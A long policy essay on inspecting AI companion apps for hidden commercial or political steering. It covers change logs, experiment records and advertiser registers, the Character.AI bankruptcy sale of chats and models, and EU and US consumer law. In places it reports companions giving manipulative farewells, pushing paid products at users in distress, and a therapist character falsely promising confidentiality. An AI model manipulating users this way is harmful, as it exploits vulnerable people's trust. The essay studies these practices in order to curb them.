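An inspector needs the full internal log of changes to a companion, rather than the short notice that users need. The log should record every change to the model, prompt, memory, ranking and filters, with the date, the reason, the person who approved it and the share of users affected. If Moonrest's maker signs a contract on 1 March and an engineer edits the instructions about tiredness on 3 March, the log makes it easy for an inspector to connect the two.

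Outsiders already record changes to companies' public documents. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, recorded for the Open Terms Archive that Anthropic had revised its privacy policy on 29 August 2025. Anthropic had previously trained on chats only if users agreed, and the new policy allowed it to do so unless they objected. Although such an archive can save only what companies publish, it would be particularly useful for AI companions, because the companies behind Nomi, HiWaifu, Paradot and Linky say they can change their terms immediately and without notice.

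An operator could hide a change behind an entry such as "quality improvements", or rewrite the change log after a complaint. Rewriting becomes much harder if each entry contains the fingerprint of the previous one and the operator deposits the latest fingerprint with a regulator every week. Altering an old entry would then change every later fingerprint, so they would no longer match the regulator's copies. This doesn't help if the operator never logs a change. Inspectors can look for missing entries by comparing the log with the software's release records and with sudden shifts in outside test results.

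### Training-data documentation

Section 3111 of California's Civil Code makes AI developers publish summaries of their training data, but these summaries can be very general. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists public data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Meta says the copyright status of its data depends on, among other things, "the nature of the specific data".

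Character.AI has also published training-data documentation. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that the company acknowledges that it trains on users' interactions and that the data it processes may contain personal information. According to Martisiute's *Character AI Privacy Settings Guide*, the company also says it takes steps to remove such information before training. Both statements can be true because filters miss some personal information.

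The company apparently has much better records than this. According to court filings by state attorneys general that Jones describes, it told a prospective buyer that it could identify, "in material respects", where each model's transferred training data came from and which consents and policies applied to it. A regulator should be able to see those records too.

For someone investigating steering, how a company selected its data matters more than where the data came from. "User interactions" could mean a random sample of chats or only those that ended in a purchase, and a model trained on the purchases could learn to sell. The documentation should therefore include the selection rules, the guidelines for the people who rated replies, and examples the company rejected. A company could evade the requirement by describing its data too broadly to show which kind of sample it used. An inspector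 can check by drawing her own random sample from the training files and comparing it with ordinary chats. If 2% of ordinary chats mention a purchase but 40% of the training examples do, the company should explain the difference.

Records of where data came from also make penalties possible. Jones describes a 2022 case in which the FTC, the US consumer protection regulator, made WW International and its subsidiary Kurbo destroy models built on children's personal data. A regulator can't target such an order precisely unless it knows which data went into which model.

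### Training targets and experiments on users

An operator could give regulators and auditors the definition of every reward it uses in training, the measures it uses to judge new versions, and a list of all its experiments on users. Each entry should include the question, the number of users, everything the operator measured, the result, and whether it released the new version.

In *AI Companions*, written for the non-profit All Tech Is Human, Polgar and Ferentinos recommend openness about system goals, training data and updates. They treat success metrics based on time spent, emotional intensity or dependency as a warning sign. Their recommendations draw on an informal survey of 108 people in their network, so they indicate what people in the field want rather than what works.

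A company can give a bad training target a pleasant name, such as "conversation quality" for the chance that a user returns the next day. Inspectors therefore need the formula behind the name. The list of experiments is even more useful because it records the company's decisions. Suppose an operator tests 40 new versions of its companion over a year and measures both return visits and users' loneliness. Nine versions increase return visits, and it releases all nine, although four of them also make people lonelier. Six versions reduce loneliness but also reduce return visits, and it releases none of them. The company has chosen return visits over users' well-being every time the two conflicted, whatever its mission statement says.

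The operator could avoid creating this evidence by not measuring loneliness. It could also leave embarrassing experiments off the list. But the software that divides users into groups normally needs its own record of each experiment, and an inspector can compare those records with the list.

### A public register of advertisers

Testers could use a public register to see who pays for a companion's recommendations. For each paid promotion, the register should list the advertiser, the product, the dates, what the advertiser pays for (such as installations), what triggers the promotion, and how many replies contained it. The operator need not publish the price.

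Testers could then compare the brands a companion favours with those in the register. If a brand appears in both, payment probably explains some of its mentions. If the companion strongly favours a brand that isn't in the register, the cause may be the model's training or an undeclared deal. An inspector would then know which accounts to ask for.

Operators could easily evade a narrow register. They could list an advertising network instead of the company behind the promotion, or accept free computing power instead of money. An owner might also use the companion to promote another of its businesses without any payment. The register should therefore name the final beneficiary and cover anything of value, including promotion of the owner's own products and political causes, though it would still miss unrecorded favours.

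### Independent audits and secure access for researchers

An independent auditor would check the other records against the working system. She would need access to the live version of the companion, the logs and the contracts, and the right to question staff privately. A company can defeat an audit by choosing a friendly auditor, limiting the audit to harmless topics, or preparing a special version of the companion for the audit. It helps if a regulator assigns the auditor, and if the auditor picks the conversations to examine and states in the published report what she was not allowed to see.

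Researchers have different questions, such as whether companions across the industry treat lonely people differently. They could work in a secure environment run by a university or regulator, where they could analyse conversations but not copy them. The operator should have no veto over what they publish. It could still obstruct their research by delaying access or removing awkward conversations from the data, so an auditor should check the sample against the full logs.

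Researchers with inside access can also run a test that outsiders can't. Suppose a companion recommended Moonrest to a woman whose saved facts include her divorce. A researcher runs the same conversation 200 times with that fact and 200 times without it, keeping everything else the same. The companion recommends Moonrest in 60 of the runs with the fact (30%) and 10 of the runs without it (5%). The difference is 25 percentage points (95% interval about 18 to 32), so in this conversation the saved fact clearly made the recommendation more likely. The test does not show that anyone intended this, but the contracts and experiment records might.

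### What regulators can already demand

Few companies would volunteer all this, so regulators will often need the legal power to demand it. In September 2025 the FTC used such a power to order information from Alphabet, Character Technologies (the maker of Character.AI), Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI (FTC, 2025). Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency demand information for a general study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) gave the companies 45 days to respond.

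Several of the FTC's questions could uncover steering. The agency asked how the companies make money from engagement, turn users' messages into replies, develop and approve characters, and use or share personal information from conversations. It also asked about testing before and after release. According to Bitdefender's *FTC Demands Answers from AI ‘Companion’ Makers on Kids’ Safety*, companies had to supply sample replies on sensitive topics and statistics on sensitive conversations with minors.

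Fifteen months later, the FTC does not appear to have published any findings. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) warned at the outset that the agency often takes years to collect the information, write a report and approve its release. By then, a company may have replaced its models several times.

The study concentrates on children, and most of the companies that received its orders are large. None of them owns any of the five apps in the Dublin study. Of the six apps whose farewells De Freitas and colleagues tested, only Character.AI belongs to a company that received an order. The makers of PolyBuzz and Talkie, which gave the most manipulative replies, received none.

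The FTC can also investigate particular companies. In October 2026 it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. These subpoenas are separate from the companion study.

California's SB 243 requires annual reports from July 2027, but they will do little to expose hidden steering. Operators must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they referred users to crisis services and describe their protocols for handling suicidal thoughts. The office will publish data from the reports. This may help protect people in danger, but an operator could report everything required without disclosing that it takes money to promote a product.

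European regulators could demand more if the EU classified companions as high-risk under the AI Act, as the AI Accountability Lab proposes. This classification would require impact assessments, human oversight, incident reports and monitoring after release. Rauh and colleagues conclude that companions meet the Act's definition of "AI systems", and the European Commission also treats them as covered, although the lab's brief confusingly describes them as distinct from such systems.

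Inspection powers carry a political risk, because a regulator that can read every system prompt could press companies to change the ones it dislikes. PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about AI systems' answers. In China, the same officials already check for both manipulation and forbidden opinions. It would be safer to limit inspectors to establishing who influenced a reply and whether the company disclosed that influence, and to publish every change they request.

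### Measures that go beyond disclosure

Inspectors also need a standard for judging what they find. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, October 2026) presents a training framework with 119 measures. It covers AI in general, but one of its exercises involves NeverAlone, a fictional companion that scores how close family members are and may keep a child's secrets from her parents.

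Several of the measures would restrict what a companion does, rather than require its maker to disclose more. Developers should prevent personalisation that exploits users' vulnerabilities, and add safeguards beyond disclosure wherever manipulation might arise. They should write down what separates legitimate influence from manipulation in their product, then monitor conversations against that standard.

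Prégent and Grinbaum would allow nudging, meaning design that gently pushes people towards a choice, only in documented, auditable situations with stated triggers and objectives. Moonrest's promotion would then need an entry such as "Trigger: user mentions tiredness after 10 p.m. Objective: installations." Few companies would want to record that. This is the most useful measure for an inspector because a missing entry would itself break the rule, so an inspector who found undocumented nudging would not have to prove that it manipulated anyone.

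The framework recommends identifying vulnerable users from their behaviour over several sessions to protect them, but an operator could use a list of these users to choose whom to sell to. An inspector should therefore find out which parts of the software can read that list.

Prégent and Grinbaum tried the framework in eleven training sessions but did not measure what participants learned or whether any product improved. Inspectors can draw good questions from it, but there is no evidence yet that it reduces manipulation.

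### Objections to inspection

Companies will object that opening their records and systems would give away trade secrets and help users get around safety rules. This is a fair reason not to publish everything, but a weak one for withholding information from an inspector who is bound to secrecy. The FTC's orders already demand detailed internal information without immediately making it public. Advertisers' names are also much less sensitive than a training method, and users need to know them even if a company calls them a trade secret.

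Privacy is a harder problem. Prégent and Grinbaum point out that audit logs improve accountability but create privacy risks, and a companion's logs are among the most intimate. Removing names may not be enough if a user has described her town, her job and her sister's illness. But an inspector can learn a lot from prompts, contracts and experiment records without reading any chats. She can then limit herself to reading a small sample of conversations, only when those records give her a reason to, and in a setting where she can't copy them. The privacy objection is also weaker when it comes from operators whose own staff can read the chats, as the developers of some small companion sites can.

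Small companies may struggle with the cost, especially if every state makes its own rules. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, favours transparency but counts nearly 100 state chatbot safety bills and warns that a patchwork of laws would complicate compliance. A common format would help, and regulators could reserve full audits for apps with many users. Exempting small operators altogether would be a mistake, because a site run by one person can steer its users too. Basic records should not cost much, since ordinary programming tools save dated versions of a prompt and a spreadsheet can list experiments and sponsors.

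Audits can also turn into box-ticking, where an auditor might confirm that a company has an anti-manipulation policy without ever testing the companion. Prégent and Grinbaum report the same criticism of ethics checklists and answer that people should discuss and prioritise the issues instead of just completing the list. That may work in a classroom, but a company paying for a clean report has little reason to encourage debate. Auditors should instead have to try to disprove specific claims, such as "no payment affects our replies", and publish their methods. The company should then have to fix any problems they find by a set date and be tested again.

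### The inspector's minimum file

An inspector should ask for the following records covering at least the past twelve months. Most of them contain no private conversations.

| Record | What it should contain | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Map of the system | Every model, supplier and program that can affect a reply | Follow several live messages from start to finish |
| Instructions | All prompts, character templates and text added during conversations, with dates and the users who received them | Compare their fingerprints with those in the reply logs |
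| Change log | Every change, its reason and who approved it | Compare it with software release records and outside tests |
| Training records | Data sources, selection rules, raters' guidelines and reward formulas | Draw a random sample from the training files |
| Experiments | Every test on users, all its measurements and the decision that followed | Compare the list with the software that assigns users to groups |
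| Money and ownership | Owners, sponsors, referral deals and other benefits | Compare contracts with the company's accounts |
| Use of personal data | What the memory store holds, which traits the software infers, and who or what can use them | Rerun conversations with individual facts removed |
| Reply selection | Rejected candidates and their scores for a random sample of replies | Recalculate the scores |
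| Warnings | Complaints, staff concerns, test failures and what managers did about them | Interview staff without managers present |
| Working access | The current companion, with and without its prompt and memory | Compare its replies with those on ordinary users' phones |

A named executive should sign a statement that the file is complete, so that the company is accountable for anything it leaves out. If time is short, the inspector should start with the records of experiments and payments. She can learn from them what the company wanted and who was paying for it, and then search the prompts and logs for the results.

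## Keeping control visible when a companion is sold

If a companion were sold, an inspector who had checked all its records would have to start again, because the new owner could change its instructions, advertisers and goals while users kept talking to the same characters. Character.AI is now being sold under the supervision of a bankruptcy court, so the contract and many of the arguments about it are public. In a private sale, the buyer could have kept them secret.

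### The July privacy policy and the October bankruptcy

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it deals with its debts. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company said it wanted to sell nearly all its assets "free and clear" of other people's claims, as far as the law allows. A user with a complaint about the old company might then be unable to pursue the new owner.

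Disney offered $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of Character.AI's technology, plus certain legal claims. Faisal (2026) reports in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* that the licence covers training and safety code but not user data or finished models. That left the app and its users' conversations for another buyer.

On 27 October the US Trustee, a Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, objected to any sale of customer data without a privacy ombudsman. The Trustee noted that Character.AI had updated its privacy policy on 1 July, apparently while it was already trying to sell its assets. Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Trustee Office Says Privacy Ombudsman Is Needed Over Possible Sale* (2026) quotes the policy's clause letting the company "disclose certain information" in connection with a sale. The Trustee called the clause ambiguous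 because disclosing data is not the same as selling it. The company replied that its policy permitted the sale and made an ombudsman unnecessary, but it would accept one "under appropriate circumstances".

Users who joined earlier may have agreed to a different version of the policy. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*, reports that the Trustee wanted the company to document earlier versions and how it had told users about changes.

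Some characters were much more reassuring than the policy. When two consumer groups tested a therapist character, it replied, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me", according to Jones. The model was probably continuing the conversation as a therapist might, and the company did not write that sentence. But a user who asks whether her secrets are safe is more likely to remember the character's answer than a clause about business transfers. The app could have answered outside the story, as it could when users ask whether a character is human.

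### What the ombudsman can do

American law calls for a consumer privacy ombudsman when a bankrupt company wants to sell personal data in breach of its privacy policy. Congress created the role partly because Toysmart, a failed online toy shop, had put its customer list up for sale.

The states pressed for an ombudsman in this case, the court agreed, and the Trustee chose Lucy Thomson, a data privacy expert. *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026) describes her remit as any sale involving user accounts, chats, sensitive personal information, AI-related assets or platform operations. That seems broad enough for her to consider both who may read old chats and how a new owner might use them to change what characters say. But she can only advise the court, and the Trustee filed notice of her appointment on 18 November, just 13 days before the auction.

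### What the buyer would receive

On 14 November the company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the opening bidder for everything outside Disney's deal. The table's list of assets comes from the court filing that Rijo (2026) describes in *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs*. The second column shows what any new owner could do with them, not this buyer's plans.

| Asset | What a new owner could do with it |
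|---|---|
| Brand, website and apps | Keep the same name and characters, so that users notice no change |
| All AI models and their weights (the numbers a model has learned) | Retrain the models or change how the software chooses replies |
| Account information and chat histories | Learn what each user has confided and how she responded to past replies |
| Advertising and analytics data | Work out which users respond to which promotions |
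| Accounts for earning money from other companies' advertisements | Continue selling advertising from the first day |

The buyer would also receive nine patents and could take over 55 contracts. The user data includes IP addresses and Character.AI's risk scores for users it had flagged, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). An unscrupulous owner could use those scores to decide whom to target.

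Suppose a woman has talked to the same character every night for two years. After the sale, the character keeps its name, its manner and its record of her divorce. The new owner adds a line to the system prompt instructing characters to recommend Moonrest, the invented sleep app, to anyone who sounds tired. She trusts the recommendation because of her two years of conversations under the previous owner, so the purchase has given the new owner trust that an ordinary advertiser would have to earn.

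The old chats could also make the steering more effective. Chai trained its reply selector on records of how users had reacted to earlier replies, and Character.AI's histories contain the same kind of reactions. A buyer could use those histories to learn which replies keep these users talking or get them to spend money.

The winning bid of $24.7 million in cash comes to about $2 for each of the app's roughly 12 million monthly users. That is a low price for access to people who already trust the characters, though the buyer must also pay to run the service.

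Nobody has shown that Smirks and Pangs has steered users or intends to, and it may run the app more responsibly than the old company did. But it will need to find money, because Character.AI reported losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Three months of losses at that rate would roughly equal the cash price, though some of the losses came from legal costs that the buyer does not expect to inherit.

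### The three reported prices

News reports have variously given the price as $10 million, $24.7 million or $32 million. Smirks and Pangs opened with a bid of $10 million in cash, and would also take over certain liabilities. It raised its cash offer to $24.7 million at the auction on 1 December, the figure reported in The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

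The next day the company announced a winning bid of "over $32 million in cash and other valuable consideration". The non-cash part must therefore be worth more than $7 million, but neither the company's announcement nor Faisal's article lists what it includes. Disney's $20 million is separate. A second bidder, Immersive Holdings LLC, offered $22.5 million plus non-cash consideration and can buy the platform if the first deal fails.

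As of 5 December 2026, the court has not approved the sale, so headlines calling Character.AI "sold" are premature. Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) lists the hearing for 7 and 8 December and completion for about 31 December.

### Who is behind the buyer

Smirks and Pangs registered in Delaware on 13 November, the day before Character.AI selected it. Kai McPheeters signed the contract on its behalf as "Authorized Signatory". The contract names no parent company or investors, according to the Illinois Attorney General, and it allows for foreign investors whose names only Character.AI would learn.

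On 19 November Character.AI asked the court to keep the buyer's financial sponsor secret. It argued that disclosure could expose the sponsor's investment strategy and make it harder to compete in AI (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). That is an ordinary business concern, but a poor reason to keep millions of people from knowing who will control their companions.

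The judge approved the opening bid on condition that the company name the backer. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) identifies the backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. Faisal adds that Octave Fund I, a venture fund the firm manages, owns all of Smirks and Pangs. Neither article names the fund's investors.

The attorneys general also found it suspicious that the only employee the buyer must hire is Character.AI's top lawyer, since the company had told the court that the two sides had no ties. The requirement does not prove a hidden connection, because a buyer of a company under investigation in several states has an obvious reason to want the lawyer who knows the cases.

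The backer's name has been slow to reach the public. In its announcement of 2 December, Character.AI called Smirks and Pangs the "next steward" of the platform and did not mention Octave. A day later, *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand* (Dent, 2026) still described the buyer as a "mystery company". A user who read both would not have learned who was backing the buyer, although the company had disclosed the name in court the week before.

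### The case for a sale

Character.AI says user information is moving with the platform so that people can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, and that it is not selling data to a data buyer. It also says the buyer is committed to high standards of safety and privacy. This deserves some weight, because without a buyer the app might close, and people attached to its characters would lose them.

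The company's creditors want the highest price, and the auction more than doubled the cash on offer. Smalley reports that at least seven families have sued over suicides or other harm to users. Any with unpaid claims may be among those creditors, so restrictions on the data could reduce the money available to people the company is accused of harming. Even Jones, who wants the court to pause the sale, accepts that the court has reason to act before the assets lose value.

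The company also says it will not transfer under-18 users' accounts or the associated data to the buyer. The states had counted more than 2.1 million such accounts among 21 million in the United States. But the exclusion probably does not cover a 19-year-old who confided in a character at 15, because her account no longer counts as an under-18 account. The states argued that the law protects chats people wrote as minors, whatever their age today. The exclusion would also miss children who gave a false age.

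Lawyers and privacy experts disagree about how far the old privacy promises would bind the buyer. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Smalley that the buyer would be bound, but could change its practices with users' consent and might offer incentives to get it. The attorneys general think the proposed terms would free the buyer from the old policy. A lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, describes bankruptcy in EPIC's *AI Weekly* as a way to "get out of all your privacy obligations free of charge".

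The court's order will probably matter more than any of these general views. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that under the contract, the order must not impose obligations the buyer has not accepted. A judge who adds protections therefore risks losing the buyer. The backup bid from Immersive Holdings, which was only $2.2 million lower in cash, reduces that risk unless Immersive objects to the same protections.

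### Models trained on the chats

Leaving children's chats out of the sale does not remove what a model has learned from them. Jones points out that models can retain personal information from training data and that other people can sometimes extract it. Kentucky's attorney general has alleged that Character.AI used children's disclosures to improve its model without verified parental consent. The buyer would receive all the models for sale, though no court has ruled that they contain unlawfully used data.

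The states asked the court to exclude models trained on certain sensitive data. They cited the Federal Trade Commission's order against WW and Kurbo over children's data, and another order that made the photo app Everalbum destroy models built with biometric information. European data protection authorities also regard deleting a model as a possible remedy.

Character.AI's owner could attach the existing characters and chat histories to a lawfully trained model. Some of the users whom Lee and colleagues studied had already moved their companions to another company's model by copying text, which suggests the app could keep some of its value without its current models, though a buyer might object that it would be worth little. Some users would dislike the change, and replacing the model would cost money, so the court should first find out which models are affected. The ombudsman could start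 with the records the company says it keeps of each model's training data.

### What the states sought and what the contract contains

Two days after Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, a coalition of 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for anyone acquiring the platform and its data, seeking to protect children and consumers in any sale (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Seeks Consumer Protections In Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). Rijo found none of these conditions in the template contract that the company filed on 5 November (*Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, 2026).

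The contract that Smirks and Pangs signed on 16 November included statements by Character.AI about users' consent, age checks and minors. These statements expire when the sale closes, so the buyer could not hold Character.AI to them afterwards, even if they turned out to be false. The table compares that contract with the objections that 42 attorneys general made later in November.

| Check | What the attorneys general sought | What the signed contract provides |
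|---|---|---|
| Beneficial owners | Rejection of the anonymous bidder | No parent company or investors named; the judge later required the backer's name |
| Permitted uses | Conditions to protect users | No limits on what the buyer may do with the data |
| Fresh consent | Exclusion of children's chats and other sensitive data | A court order allowing the transfer without further consent |
| Deletion | Objected that the buyer could ignore deletion requests | No duty to honour them |
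| Models trained on the data | Exclusion of models trained on sensitive data | Transfer of all models |
| Notice of changes in behaviour | Not mentioned in Illinois's summary | No commitment |

The contract predates the auction, and the terms for under-18 accounts appear to have changed since. The buyer may have accepted other conditions too, and the judge can still require more.

### Six checks before a companion changes hands

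A court should start by identifying the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the buyer. It should also ask what else they own, since they could use the companions to promote their other businesses. The app should show users the owner's name, because few of them read court filings.

The court should then limit what the new owner may do with old chats. Character.AI justifies transferring them by saying that users can keep their histories. For that, the owner needs to store the chats and show them to the person who wrote them, and a companion also needs some of them as memory. The court should ban uses that serve neither purpose, such as targeting advertisements, building lists of vulnerable people or training new models. A serious buyer that says it does not want these uses should have little trouble accepting the ban.

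Saubestre argues that users should have to opt in before a seller passes on their data. The new owner could ask users the first time they open the app, and keep their old chats locked until they answer. People who never return would not need their old chats, so the owner could delete the chats after a fixed period.

The 2025 bankruptcy of the genetic-testing company 23andMe suggests that courts may not require this. The company proposed moving the data of about 13 million customers to a new subsidiary, then selling that subsidiary to a non-profit led by 23andMe's co-founder. More than 30 states and the District of Columbia initially objected, according to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri. The ombudsman and states wanted customers to opt in, but according to a summary by the legal research service Midpage, the court held that genetic-privacy laws did not require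 separate consent for either step. Character.AI's chats would go directly to an outside company, and different laws apply, so the result could differ.

The 23andMe deal also shows that control can change without another transfer of data. If Octave later sold Smirks and Pangs itself, the chats would stay in the same company, but someone else would control the characters. A rule limited to data transfers would not cover such a sale, so the duty to notify users and respect the limits on old chats should apply to every change of control.

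Users should be able to delete their data before and after the sale, and the new owner should have to confirm that it has deleted the data. The court also needs to decide what happens to data that is not transferred. Character.AI has promised not to transfer under-18 accounts, but it did not say in its announcement whether it will delete them. The buyer should receive each model's training records along with its weights, and should have to retrain or replace any model built on data the old company had no right to use.

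Finally, the new owner should tell users when it changes how their companions behave. Before the sale closes, the old company could give the court digital fingerprints of its prompts, models and reply-selection settings. For at least a year, the new owner would then have to announce each important change, and an inspector could check its announcements against the fingerprints.

Outside examiners don't need to wait for the court to ask a set of popular characters about products and politics, say goodbye to them, and record the replies. If they do this before the sale closes, they can repeat the same conversations each month under the new owner and compare the replies. Character.AI expects to close the sale around 31 December, so examiners who want a comparison need to record the first conversations this month.

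## Deciding when disclosure is not enough

Disclosure works against steering that depends on being hidden, but it does much less against steering that exploits a weakness, because someone can know what is happening and still be too lonely or upset to resist. Suppose Character.AI's new owner announced every change it made to its characters. A user would learn that her companion had started recommending products, but the announcement would not stop it from doing so on the nights when she felt worst.

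The experiments on labels give some reason to doubt that disclosure is enough. Telling people a chatbot's purpose removed only about half of its influence, and labels barely reduced the number of people who chose sponsored books. But lawmakers could demand better notices, so these results alone don't justify a ban. Supporters of a ban also need to explain why the practice is wrong even when the user understands it.

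### The case for keeping sales out of the conversation

Figueroa, a legal scholar at Durham University, bases such a reason on how people interpret what a companion says. Shoppers expect a sales pitch, but people come to a companion under what Figueroa calls norms of care. They want reassurance, intimacy or someone to listen, and the operator markets the app as a place to find them. If the companion then recommends a product in the same voice, the user is likely to take the recommendation as more care and so misunderstand why it was made, even if every claim in it is true.

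Figueroa draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that each social setting has its own rules about who may learn what, and for what purpose. A hotel can reasonably monitor chats with its booking bot to check the answers, but the same monitoring would be an intrusion if the chatbot imitated someone's dead husband. Figueroa also thinks advertising damages the whole conversation. After one sales pitch, a user has reason to wonder whether a question like "how did you sleep?" is leading to another pitch.

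Claire Boine's experience with Replika fits this argument well. She had told the operator what kind of conversation she wanted by setting the app to friendship mode. The operator still used a different kind to sell to her, when the app offered her the blurred selfie and the subscription.

Figueroa's argument depends on users' expectations, which can change. If every companion carried advertising for ten years, users would expect it, and the argument would weaken just as the practice spread. Figueroa answers that the law helps to create such expectations and need not wait for companies to set them. That is a good answer, but it means that his argument rests partly on a view of what companionship should be, and not only on what users currently believe.

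### A labelled advertisement and a request for advice

Suppose the app prints "Paid advertisement" above the recommendation, in type as large as the reply. It is not entirely clear whether Figueroa would allow this. In his summary, he calls for a ban on undisclosed promotion, but he later wants to keep out any advertising "embedded within dialogue or attributed to the chatbot's persona".

The argument about misleading users supports only the narrower ban, since someone who understands the label knows that the sentence is an advertisement. The wider ban needs an argument about exploitation. The user confided in the companion because it seemed to be listening, and the operator sold an advertiser the chance to respond. She learns this from the label only after she has confided. This argument seems persuasive when the advertisement uses the companion's voice and responds to a confession. It is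 much weaker against a labelled banner beside the chat that every user sees, regardless of what they have said.

Now suppose she asks, "Which moisturiser should I buy for dry skin?" She has brought up shopping herself, and refusing to name a product would not help her. Under Figueroa's argument the companion can still recommend one, because an unpaid recommendation is not advertising. A paid recommendation is harder to defend. She probably still expects advice from someone on her side, and would feel cheated, as she would if a friend she took shopping turned out to be on commission. A reasonable rule would keep the companion's own answer unpaid and let the app offer a separate, labelled list of sponsored products she could choose to open.

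But one question about moisturiser should not permit the operator to advertise for the rest of the evening. Figueroa points to the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, a 2010 American law aimed at offers from other companies that appear just after an online purchase, when customers think they have finished buying. Companion users, by contrast, may not realise that the selling has started. The rule should not treat "I hate my skin" as a request for a product.

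### One beauty recommendation under European law

Figueroa gives the example of a companion that responds to a user's low self-esteem by recommending a beauty product. Suppose a woman writes that she looked in the mirror and hated what she saw. Her companion replies, "That hurts to read. You deserve some kindness tonight. Lumenza is lovely on dry skin." Suppose also that Lumenza, a fictional €60 serum, is good for dry skin, and that its maker pays the companion's operator for each sale.

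The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers dealings between businesses and consumers. Under Article 7, a company misleads by omission if it leaves out information that the average consumer needs, or hides a commercial intent that is not already clear from the context. The omission must also be likely to lead that consumer to make a "transactional decision", such as a purchase, that they would not otherwise have made. The unlabelled Lumenza reply very probably meets both conditions. A regulator would need evidence of the payment, but would not have to show that any claim about the serum was false.

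If the same reply were clearly labelled, Article 7 would do little about it. The directive's rules on aggressive practices might still apply, because one factor under them is whether a trader knowingly exploits a misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair someone's judgement. A recent bereavement could well count, but feeling bad about one's appearance for an evening might not, and the operator could argue that none of its staff knew about it. If nobody pays for the recommendation and the model just learned to name Lumenza, there may be no commercial intent to disclose.

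The directive's usual test, the "average consumer" standard, is also a poor fit. A 2026 report by SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique, a law clinic in Paris, and BEUC, the umbrella group for Europe's consumer organisations, criticises the standard for assuming a reasonably informed person who chooses rationally. The directive has a separate test for groups who are vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, but low self-esteem does not clearly fall under any of these.

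Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans some manipulative systems outright, and two of its prohibitions could apply to companions. The first covers systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The second covers systems that take advantage of people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their particular social or economic circumstances. Both apply only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

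Selling a user a €60 serum would almost certainly not count as significant harm. Selling slimming pills to someone with an eating disorder might, as might persuading a user to spend her savings. Psychological harm can count, but as the law clinic and BEUC read the European Commission's examples, a companion's harm is significant when it involves dependency or addiction that may end in injury to the user or someone else. They object that this tolerates manipulation up to a threshold. Another gap is that the second prohibition's list of vulnerabilities does not cover loneliness or grief, although companions attract many lonely and grieving people.

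Under Article 5, an operator could be liable for some manipulation that its model learned, if the harm was serious enough. Both prohibitions cover systems that have the *effect* of distorting behaviour as well as those with that objective, and the Commission's guidelines tie "purposefully" to the product's intended use rather than the developer's state of mind. Figueroa's criticism that Article 5 depends on bad intent, which companies can deny, is therefore too pessimistic.

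### The same recommendation under American law

Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive and unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to her choice. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent to deceive. The unlabelled Lumenza reply would make a strong deception case, because people judge a friend's suggestion differently from an advertisement. The case would be much harder to make if the reply carried a prominent label and made only true claims.

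The FTC can find a practice unfair even if it deceives no one. It must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. Small losses to many people can add up to a substantial injury. If a million users each wasted $60, they would lose $60 million in total. But the operator would reply that people could ignore a labelled advertisement, and that advertising keeps the app free.

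Figueroa cites the FTC's 1997 action over Joe Camel, the cartoon used to advertise Camel cigarettes, as a case of selling disguised as children's entertainment. The case is a useful comparison but a weak precedent, because the complaint concerned children taking up smoking, a far more serious harm than buying a serum.

The FTC also has limited power to recover money. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency could not use one section of the Act to obtain refunds directly from courts. Figueroa suggests that the agency instead use its power to write specific rules against unfair and deceptive practices. Such a rule could ban paid recommendations in a companion's voice before anyone had to prove injury, though the rulemaking procedure is slow. The California and New York companion laws do not ban conversational advertising.

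### Why political steering mostly falls outside these laws

Consumer law protects people as buyers. If a companion persuades a woman to oppose immigration, she has changed her mind without buying anything. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposed replacement for the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, keeps this limit by covering only business-to-consumer commercial practices.

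Consumer law could still cover a political conversation if the companion asked for money or sold a subscription to a partisan magazine. It could also apply if a company advertised a companion as politically neutral while secretly instructing it to favour a party, because the company would be misleading customers about what they were buying. Article 5 of the AI Act is not limited to purchases, but a regulator would have to explain how a changed opinion had significantly harmed someone, and few people would want officials to make that judgement regularly.

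### BEUC's proposals

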